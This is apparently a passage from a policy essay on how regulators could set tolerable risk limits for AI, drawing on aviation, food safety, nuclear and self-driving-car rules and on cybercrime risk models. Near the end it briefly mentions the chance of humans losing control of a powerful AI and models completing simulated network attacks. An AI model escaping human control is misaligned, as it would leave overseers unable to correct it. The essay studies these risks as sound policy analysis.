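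Legislators sometimes set the baseline through a short exclusion. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible to ordinary people. *My takes on SB 1047* argues that this made the baseline very generous to developers, since ordinary people could already get most available information from AI models that the bill didn't cover. SB 53 instead excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This takes other AI models out of the baseline, at least for information. The committee's analyses trace the approach to the governor's expert working group, which advised policymakers to ask whether models add to the risks people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. But the older sources are changing too, and it is unclear whether a website counts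 as another source if someone posts a model's answer on it.

### How permitted steps add up

A baseline of current models rises every time someone releases a more dangerous one. In the ministry's case, the new model passes because it raises the yearly chance of an attack by only 0.8 in 1,000, from last year's 2.6 to 3.4. Next year the baseline is 3.4, so another model that adds 0.8 passes as well. If ten models follow the new one and each adds 0.8, the yearly chance reaches 11.4 in 1,000, nearly six times what it was without AI, although no developer broke the rule.

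Risk grows faster if the limit is a percentage. If each model may raise the current risk by 30%, ten models take it from 3.4 to about 47 in 1,000. Raman and colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth, and call judging each new release only against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms for a different reason. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Under an absolute limit, risk can still build up across releases, though more slowly.

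Ziosi and colleagues compare AI companies' use of marginal risk with a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "overall at least as good". A new railway system, for instance, must introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. This baseline also moves, but only towards safety, because a new system gets no allowance for extra risk. Total risk rises under the ministry's rule because the rule combines a moving baseline with a new allowance for every model. The ministry could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular year, or by limiting the total risk as well as each increase.

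### Marginal risk in company policies

AI companies don't agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or competitors' models. They worry about a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 company policies, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. In its April 2025 policy, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

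The argument for doing this is that a restriction is only useful if it prevents harm. If criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking hospitals, blocking a second one deprives honest users of it without protecting any patients. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It considers the added risk minimal if such a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

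This argument depends on comparing what criminals can actually do with each model. A closed model may have the same capabilities as an open one but refuse to help attackers, and its developer can monitor users or withdraw it. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards and keep their copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* itself cautions that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm could follow, since later modifications can weaken a model's protections. It also criticizes most evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with existing tools.

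Competitors' plans are harder to justify as a baseline than their past releases. Koessler and colleagues describe how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each could then truthfully say that its restraint would make little difference, even though the companies had created the danger together.

Whether a rival's model belongs in the baseline depends on who is deciding. One company can't recall another company's model, so it has some reason to take that model as given. A regulator with authority over both companies can restrict both, so it has much less reason to take either model as given. Even a regulator can't retrieve an open model that people have already downloaded. These differences in control rule out some baselines, but they don't settle whether the public ever accepted the risk that earlier models added, which is another contested premise.

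### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have developed a human baseline furthest for self-driving cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

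Before the Act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The law commissions regarded the choice as political. In 2022 the government favoured the competent and careful driver, because the average includes people who drive while drunk, tired or distracted. The favoured standard was also familiar, since British courts already used it to decide whether someone had driven carelessly or dangerously.

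The difference can be large. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers are careful and have one crash per million miles, while the other ten have 11, for an average of two. Replacing all 100 drivers with self-driving cars that have 1.5 crashes per million miles would reduce crashes by a quarter, but the people who had been driving carefully would be in more danger, because their crash rate would rise by 50%. The cars would meet the Act's aim of safer roads but would still be less safe than a careful driver.

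Critics can fairly object that the stricter baseline would keep this car off the road and so allow crashes the car would have prevented. Supporters can reply that a careful driver shouldn't have to accept more danger because other people drive drunk. Both positions are reasonable, and regulators can't use crash statistics to choose between them. The statistics are also incomplete, because nobody records the mileage of careful drivers separately. Regulators will have to estimate careful drivers' crash rate, perhaps by removing crashes that involve alcohol or fatigue from the total, and will get different answers depending on which crashes they remove.

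The rules are not yet complete. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It also said companies could run small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, before the full authorisation scheme is in place.

A similar baseline could work for AI models that do other jobs with recognised standards of care. For example, a model's medical advice could be compared with what a careful and competent doctor would have said. The baseline helps little with deliberate misuse, because no profession has a standard for how much help a careful person should give to someone attacking a hospital. For misuse, the ministry still has to compare a world with the model to one without it.

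## Choosing how much risk to tolerate

The health ministry gave no reason for tolerating an added one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a deadly hospital attack, and choosing a harm and a baseline doesn't justify that number. Regulators of aircraft, food and nuclear power have faced the same problem for decades, and some wrote down how they arrived at their numbers.

Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, ask people what they would accept, compare costs with benefits, or rely on experts. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in several industries and found that most regulators seem to have instead copied a figure from another industry or country. Copied limits are only as well justified as the original figures.

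### Four ways to justify a number

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known case for looking at the risks people already accept, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so accident statistics would show that balance. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for activities such as skiing, flying and using electric power. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them, and that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

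The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues criticised this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) and the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may live with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or lack the power to change it. A miner in a town with one employer hasn't necessarily decided that the mine is safe enough. The method also turns past conditions, including any unfairness in who bore the risks, into a standard for the future. With AI, people have also had little time to reach any balance.

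In a 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. Seventy-six members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For each one, they could call the risk acceptable, say how many times riskier it could be, or say how many times safer it should be. They thought many existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. But they were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities and from voluntary ones, which supports part of his theory.

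Survey answers can depend on how a question is worded. Fischhoff and colleagues warned of this problem for unfamiliar risks, about which people may have no settled opinion. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people chose between programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% did.

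Cost-benefit analysis calculates a number instead of asking people for one. Suppose a safeguard that costs $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a hospital attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the ministry values preventing a death at $10 million. If an attack kills ten people on average, the safeguard prevents 0.009 deaths a year, worth $90,000, so the ministry shouldn't buy it. If an attack kills 1,000 people on average, the safeguard is worth $9 million a year, so the ministry should buy it. The answer changes at about 111 deaths per attack, but nobody knows whether the true average is above or below that.

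Fischhoff and colleagues objected that such calculations can look more complete and precise than they are. Analysts have to put prices on lives and decide which effects to count, and a total can hide that one group benefits while another bears the risk. Ziosi and colleagues also consider the method poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty, especially where harms are hard to quantify. Few regulators have used it systematically to set a limit, although Koessler and colleagues name international shipping as an exception.

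Experts can combine evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, and they know what engineers can achieve. Fischhoff and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that technical knowledge doesn't make anyone an authority on how much a life is worth or who should bear a risk. For example, knowing how often a model breaks into hospital computers gives a security expert no special insight into how many break-ins patients should tolerate. Experts can also be overconfident when they go beyond their data, and may adopt the outlook of the clients who pay them.

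Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no method for deciding how much risk to accept is free of value judgements, and that searching for an objective method may hide the judgements involved. They also argued that people accept options that carry risks, rather than risks by themselves, so the acceptable level of risk depends on the alternatives. Surgery with a one-in-a-thousand risk may be a good choice for someone with a fatal illness but a poor one for someone who could take a pill instead.

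Some numbers can still be much better than others. The four methods have different weaknesses, so a regulator can learn something when they agree and look for the disputed premise when they don't.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures rests partly on an assumption, though it looks scientifically exact. According to AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, the calculation begins with accident records and uses the assumption in its last step.

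| Step | Result per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | About 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| Share caused by the aircraft's systems: about a tenth | 1 in 10 million | Measured |
| New designs should do no worse than this | 1 in 10 million in total | Chosen goal |
| About 100 failure conditions could be catastrophic | – | Assumed |
| Each condition gets an equal share | 1 in 1 billion each | Assumed |

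The guidance says that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". Some such figure was needed because engineers can't check the total risk until they have analysed every system on the aircraft, whereas a limit for each failure condition lets the team working on the brakes check its own work without waiting for the other teams.

If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each would have to stay below one in 10 billion to keep the same total. If engineers still held each one to one in a billion, the total would be one in a million per hour, ten times the goal and as high as the old accident rate from all causes combined. But if the true number were between 50 and 200, the limit for each condition would only range from one in 500 million to one in 2 billion. So if 100 is roughly right, it is a reasonable choice, even though the evidence does not single out that exact number.

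A different line of reasoning leads to a similar number. US guidance describes failures this rare as ones that nobody expects to happen during the life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure with a one in a billion chance per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. At one in 10 million per hour, it would probably happen about nine times.

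Regulators don't have to divide the total risk they allow among separate dangers in advance. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US authorities once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. The authorities later replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which is close to their sum. Launch companies now have to add up the three risks, but no longer have to keep each one below its own limit.

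### One in a million cancers

A 1958 US law banned food additives that cause cancer in animals, but chemists kept getting better at detecting tiny traces, and nobody could show that any trace was perfectly safe. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested treating a dose as "virtually safe" if it caused cancer in no more than one person in 100 million. According to Kathryn Kelly, who traced the history of the number in 1991, Mantel later said they had pulled the number out of a hat.

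In 1973, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million as the limit for traces of animal drugs in meat, but its final rule in 1977 changed this to one in a million. It thought the stricter limit would restrict useful drugs without giving the public much extra protection. If all of the roughly 210 million Americans then alive had been exposed at the limit, one in 100 million would have meant about two extra cancers over their lifetimes, and one in a million about 210, or three a year. The FDA's reason supports loosening the limit, but not by exactly a factor of 100.

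Other rules set different limits. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million for cleaning up polluted sites. California requires a warning when exposure to a chemical poses a cancer risk above one in 100,000. All these figures are lifetime risks. A lifetime limit of one in a million is about 70 times stricter than the yearly limit of one in a million that British nuclear regulators use, because over 70 years it allows a risk of only about one in 70 million per year.

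The method for estimating the risk can matter more than the limit. Scientists can't observe a risk of one in a million in a few hundred rats, so they give the rats large doses and extrapolate. Suppose they find that a large dose causes tumours in 10% of the rats. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the dose for people would have to be 100,000 times smaller to reduce the risk to one in a million. Under the curve that Mantel and Bryan used, it would have to be only about 3,000 times smaller. The experiment doesn't test either curve at such low doses, or the assumption that people respond as rats do.

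With Mantel and Bryan's curve, even their limit of one in 100 million would require a dose only about 21,000 times smaller. A limit of one in a million with a straight line is therefore stricter than one in 100 million with their curve. In 1979 the FDA proposed switching to a straight line, so someone who followed only the risk limit would have missed a change that could outweigh the earlier relaxation of that limit. A published risk limit means little unless the regulator also specifies how to estimate the risk.

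### What the British nuclear limits measure

Britain's limits on nuclear risk came out of a public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sizewell B. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry.

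For workers, HSE set the highest tolerable risk of death at about one in 1,000 per year. It found from accident figures that this was about the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. This is Starr's method applied to jobs, and it has the same weakness. If British mines had been safer in the 1980s, the limit for nuclear workers would presumably have been stricter, even though radiation would have been just as dangerous.

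HSE set the limit for members of the public at one in 10,000 per year, a tenth of the limit for workers. People living near a plant don't choose the risk as workers do, which is a reason for a stricter limit, but the factor of ten looks like a judgement rather than a measurement. HSE remarked that the limit happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. It also set a level of one in a million per year, below which a risk is "broadly acceptable" and operators need not spend money to reduce it further. This is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE thought did not worry people or change how they behave.

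In HSE's own text, these limits apply to the yearly risk to any *individual* member of the public from a single large plant. Koessler and colleagues give them "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat this, which is confusing because it could suggest a limit on the chance that a plant kills anybody. If 100,000 people lived near a plant and each faced a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000, one would expect ten deaths a year. If one in 10,000 were instead the yearly chance that the plant killed anybody, one would expect about one fatal accident in 10,000 years.

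A separate limit covers large accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees the industry, and its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps HSE's figures for individuals. The draft also treats the total chance of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people as unacceptable above one in 100,000 per year. Regulators need both kinds of limit because a remote plant could endanger its few neighbours without threatening a large disaster, while a plant near a city could threaten a large disaster even if the risk to each resident were low.

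HSE also had to decide whose risk to average. The second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of one in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on which workers an operator counts. An operator could meet the limit by counting more office staff, without making the reactor hall any safer. HSE accepted the inquiry's figure of one in 100,000 for the public as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because designers could achieve it.

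### A band instead of a line

HSE requires operators to make risks between its upper and lower levels "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The closer a plant's risk is to the upper level, the more HSE expects the operator to spend for the same improvement. HSE calls risks in this band *tolerable* rather than acceptable, because people live with them for the benefits, provided someone keeps trying to reduce them.

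Suppose 2,000 people live near a plant and each faces a yearly risk of death from it of 5 in 100,000. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing about one death over 20 years. If the only rule is a yearly limit of one in 10,000, the plant already passes, so the operator has no duty to install the valve even if it costs £100.

Within a band, whether an operator must adopt a safety measure depends on how its cost compares with the value the regulator places on preventing a death. Suppose that value is £2 million and a valve would prevent one death. The operator clearly has to buy the valve if it costs £100,000, and doesn't have to if it costs £200 million. At £3 million, the cost exceeds the benefit but is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the operator may still have to buy it. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which safety measures exist or what they cost. As measures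 get cheaper, operators have to adopt more of them, even if the £2 million figure stays the same.

A band also makes the exact position of its edges less important. Moving the upper level from one in 10,000 to one in 11,000 would make little difference to plants whose operators already have to reduce risk wherever they reasonably can. ONR's draft also allows an old plant above the upper level to keep running if the operator shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, but inspectors should look for a plan to bring the risk down.

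This flexibility requires someone to decide what "grossly disproportionate" means in each case. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation. ALARP also depends on inspectors who understand the plant and can challenge what the operator tells them. A band therefore replaces one disputed number with many smaller judgements that can reflect local facts.

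British inspectors don't treat the numbers as decisive. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) says the argument for running a plant at a temporarily higher risk should not rely solely on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer period. The 2026 draft repeats this and adds that the risk framework has no legal status of its own. Inspectors use the framework to decide where to focus and when to consider enforcement.

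The draft also changes the purpose of the lower edge. ONR proposes renaming it from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" to make clear that it is not a target for operators. ONR (2026) explained when it opened a consultation in July that inspectors should not seek improvements below that level, even where some are technically possible. For people outside a site, the level for radiation from normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts per year. ONR based this on the doses around existing and modern plants, how accurately people can measure them, and what the law already expects. These reasons are relevant, but they would probably support 0.08 just as well.

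The figures for deaths may change as well. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) links the revision to a government taskforce that had called for revised guidance on tolerability. In July 2026 ONR was still waiting for a government expert panel's findings on the subject, and said it would update its framework when it had them.

### The case for numerical limits on AI

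Proposals for AI have described the form of a limit more clearly than its numbers. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit on cyberattacks, but leave blank both the amount of damage and how much its probability may rise. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these numbers because the public bears the risk.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit puts different dangers on the same scale. A company that sets capability thresholds separately might unknowingly accept a 1 in 100 chance of a deadly cyberattack while spending heavily to keep an equally deadly biological attack below 1 in 100,000. With a common scale, it could see that the next dollar should go to cybersecurity. They acknowledge that estimating the risks would reveal this even without a limit, but a limit makes it harder to ignore the estimate.

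A risk limit also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards. If a regulator required a particular filter on a model's answers, developers might have to keep using it after someone had invented a better one. Under a risk limit, they could switch, but the regulator would have to check that the new safeguard keeps the risk below the limit, which takes far more expertise than checking that a filter is switched on.

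The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few relevant incidents, and the useful information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Doing so is much harder for a model that people use for almost anything.

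Because companies are tempted to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps towards a harm. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain an agent, and another how much it helps them release it. Someone who sees only one step can't easily adjust the final estimate, though a company could still influence it by choosing which experts to ask and how to divide the steps.

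People also disagree about values, and refusing to write down a number doesn't avoid that disagreement. A company that releases a model accepts some risk on other people's behalf whether or not it says how much. If it writes the number down, critics can dispute it.

Anyone who sets a numerical risk limit for AI will have to divide up a total, as aviation regulators did. Since the risks from successive models add up, the ministry might apply its limit of one in 1,000 to all of a year's releases together. If ten developers each released two models that year, each model could add a risk of only one in 20,000. The ministry would have to guess how many models there will be, just as aviation regulators had to guess the number of failure conditions.

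The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' business cycles, but point out that this could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Benefits are even harder to measure. Shipping regulators decided how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, using companies' revenue to represent benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Another business method is to estimate *risk-bearing capacity*, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering itself. This suits a bank's shareholders better than the public, because a disaster that kills a million people may be little worse for a company than one that kills a thousand if either would bankrupt it.

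A band could help when risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly risk from a model at 1 in 2,000 and another at 1 in 50,000. If the ministry used a single limit of 1 in 10,000, the groups would reach opposite conclusions. Both estimates would fall within a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the groups would agree that the developer may release the model but must add every reasonably practicable safeguard. Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar, with several limits that trigger different duties, such as telling the board, informing a regulator or paying for outside tests.

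### Rare and irreversible harms

The established limits were made for accidents that kill one person or perhaps a few hundred. They differ widely when applied to a disaster that kills a million people.

| Rule | Highest yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people |
|---|---|
| No individual faces more than one in a million (HSE's lower level), with victims spread evenly over the world's 8.3 billion people | About 1 in 120 |
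| ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 people, adjusted to give the same expected number of deaths | 1 in a billion |
| The Dutch nuclear rule, which makes the permitted chance fall with the square of the number of deaths | 1 in a quadrillion |

The top row shows that a limit on individual risk is unsuitable for global disasters. Under that limit, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing *everyone* would count as broadly acceptable, since each person would face a risk of one in a million. An activity that kills about 8,300 scattered people every year would be rated the same as one that will probably kill nobody for centuries but might end humanity.

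The other two rules differ by a factor of a million because they reflect different attitudes to large disasters. ONR's figure, scaled in this way, treats 1,000 deaths in one event as exactly as bad as 1,000 separate deaths, while the Dutch rule treats the single event as much worse. Neither attitude is a mistake, so the choice between them is a contested premise. Countries already differ even on much smaller accidents. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

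There is reason to set stricter limits on harms that nobody can undo. After a reactor accident, regulators can study what went wrong and correct a limit that was too loose, but nobody could do so after human extinction. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more severe and less reversible harms, and Raman and colleagues also want thresholds to include margins for uncertain estimates. But caution can cause permanent losses too. If it delays a cure by five years, people will die whom the cure would have saved. A margin should therefore reflect how likely the benefits are and whether people could get them more safely.

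During the Second World War, some scientists on the US atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The world's population was about 2.3 billion, so that limit allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. In 2025, Max Tegmark of MIT gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI, and urged companies to calculate it.

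Compton's colleagues could at least use known physics to calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model might escape control or how a terrorist might use one. A good safety record doesn't help much with such small probabilities either. Twenty years without a catastrophe would only show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance had been below about 14%. For rare disasters, Raman and colleagues expect risk estimates to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If the range runs from one in 100 to one in 10 million, the risk is above a limit of one in a billion, but it could be above or below a limit of one in 100,000.

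One option is to look for a decision that would turn out tolerably under many different assumptions, rather than for the right probability. Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach, *robust decision making*, which is already used in climate and disaster planning. A developer might find that releasing a model to a few vetted hospitals first works reasonably well whether the risk of misuse is high or low, while releasing it to everyone works well only if the risk is low. The approach avoids relying on a single estimate of the risk, but people still have to decide which outcomes are tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues say it is largely untested whether the approach suits advanced AI.

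By late 2026, no leading developer or government seems to have adopted a binding limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. In April, Ziosi and colleagues reported that the industry still relied mostly on capability thresholds, which give little information about how likely harm is. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined.

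Companies still tolerate some risk. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can imply a risk tolerance that the developer never states. A developer that adds safeguards only once its model can guide an amateur through building a weapon has decided that the risk from a slightly weaker model is tolerable, even if it has never estimated that risk.

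## Turning a tolerable risk into a capability threshold

A regulator that has decided how much risk to tolerate still needs to know which capability would push the risk over that limit, because capabilities are what it can test. Koessler and colleagues recommend working this out with a *risk model*, which describes the steps that lead from a capability to harm and gives an estimate for each. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

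*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Analysts who study the misuse of AI have some figures of this kind for cybercrime, but hardly any for biological weapons.

### Attempts, successes and damage

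A risk model for misuse begins with a scenario, which specifies who attacks, whom they attack and roughly how. Analysts then estimate the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h). Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between expected harm with the model (marked 1) and without it (marked 0), summed over all the scenarios:

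added harm = sum of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 1,000 times a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to one in 50, the expected harm becomes $30 million, so the model adds $20 million.

The health ministry can run this calculation backwards from its limit, an added 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills ten or more people. Suppose criminals would use the model for 50 extra break-in attempts a year, and one in 10,000 successful break-ins kills that many people. The model reaches the limit when one attempt in five succeeds, which is the threshold the ministry's advisers chose.

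But if criminals made 500 extra attempts, the threshold would have to be one in 50. And if only one break-in in 100,000 were so deadly, a model could succeed in all 50 attempts and still stay within the limit. The ministry can test the success rate on simulated networks, but it has to learn the other two numbers by studying criminals and hospitals.

### What the companies' wording leaves open

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put the thresholds in AI companies' policies on a common scale of this kind. They want a shared minimum because a company with a vague or loose threshold pressures its rivals to relax theirs.

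The three companies compared took very different approaches to cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on outcomes, and applies when a model helps enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on abilities, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold at all. In an earlier version, the company had listed the danger but said the right threshold was not yet clear.

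These differences mattered in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two out of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six out of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, looked at more companies and found that their thresholds typically did not describe the threat specifically. Meta and Magic were among the exceptions. Meta described an automated break-in at a company that follows the best security practices, for much less than the black-market price. Magic, which develops AI for programming, would act if a model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Nvidia,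 Cohere and Naver acknowledged the danger without setting a threshold.

### From $500 billion to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues begin with the harm that cybercrime does without AI. They use an estimate from early 2026 of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is based on global security spending and on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world. It omits stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report the crime.

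They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For messages meant to trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and an average loss of $10,000, which comes to $80 billion. Next, they suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview is available to the public, that criminals use it to make 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these extra attempts succeed. The extra attempts would cost victims $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion a year in losses.

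For the tolerable amount they borrow the $1 billion in California's and New York's laws. Since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, a developer would have to restrict the model until criminals had only about 1.5% of the effective access that a public release would give them. The result changes a good deal between the two ends of the interval:

| Who can use the model | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
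|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who may also download and alter it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone who signs up | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone who signs up, with stronger filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| *Access that keeps added harm at $1 billion* | *7.4%* | *1.5%* | *0.7%* |

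The figure for public access exceeds $1 billion in every column. It would drop below that only if the baseline fell to about $7 billion, which is less than half of what victims reported to the FBI alone. The conclusion about vetted customers is much less secure. At the central baseline, it would change if vetting let through just over three times as much misuse as Anterola and colleagues assumed.

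They are open about how much they assumed. The $500 billion comes from outside research, and they based the success rate for break-ins at large companies on simulated attacks. But they chose the ten shares themselves to add up to $500 billion, and they also estimated the number of extra attempts and the effect of each restriction themselves. They call the percentages targets for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguard meets them.

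The table therefore understates the uncertainty, because it varies only the baseline. If the model increased password-stealing attempts by 0.3% instead of 20%, and the increases in other kinds of attack were proportionally smaller, public access would add only about $1 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If criminals who were already active improved as much, the model would add about $164 billion and the limit on access would fall to 0.6%.

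Defenders can use AI too, and Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main figure. About 73% of the added harm comes from simple, common crimes, which automated defences may be good at stopping. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Another weakness is that the ten kinds of attack overlap. A criminal may steal a password to lock up a company's files for ransom, so the two crimes aren't independent. Jackson and colleagues would use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts could then estimate how much more likely a ransom attack becomes after a password theft, and update the whole network when new crime figures arrive. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that getting well-calibrated estimates from experts for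 all these connections is hard.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion limit also measures something different from the $67.9 billion, because California's law covers only single incidents, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

Of the ten kinds of attack, only disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale cost more than $1 billion on average. By the paper's figures, the model would cause one extra successful attack of either kind about every 380 years. Attacks through a company's suppliers cost $500 million on average, so some might also cost more than $1 billion, and the model would cause an extra successful one about every three years. Someone worried about rare disasters could therefore find the model fairly safe, while someone worried about total losses would find it intolerable.

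Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and describe the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference point. But legislators who classed a single billion-dollar disaster as catastrophic did not thereby judge a billion dollars of scattered fraud to be equally bad, so a regulator who wants a yearly limit would need to justify one separately.

### A line at the first success

Anterola and colleagues don't use this arithmetic to set their lowest cyber threshold, and it would have produced a different one. In their calculation, even a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion a year, nearly all of it through simpler crimes, so a limit of $1 billion would require restrictions on far weaker models.

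One could still derive a threshold from their figures by counting only break-ins at large companies, which the simulation resembles most. If the success rate in the simulation held in real life, the added harm from these break-ins would reach $1 billion a year at a success rate of about 3%. The threshold would be 17% with the lower baseline and 2% with the higher one. That range is wide, but it rules out waiting until a model succeeds half the time.

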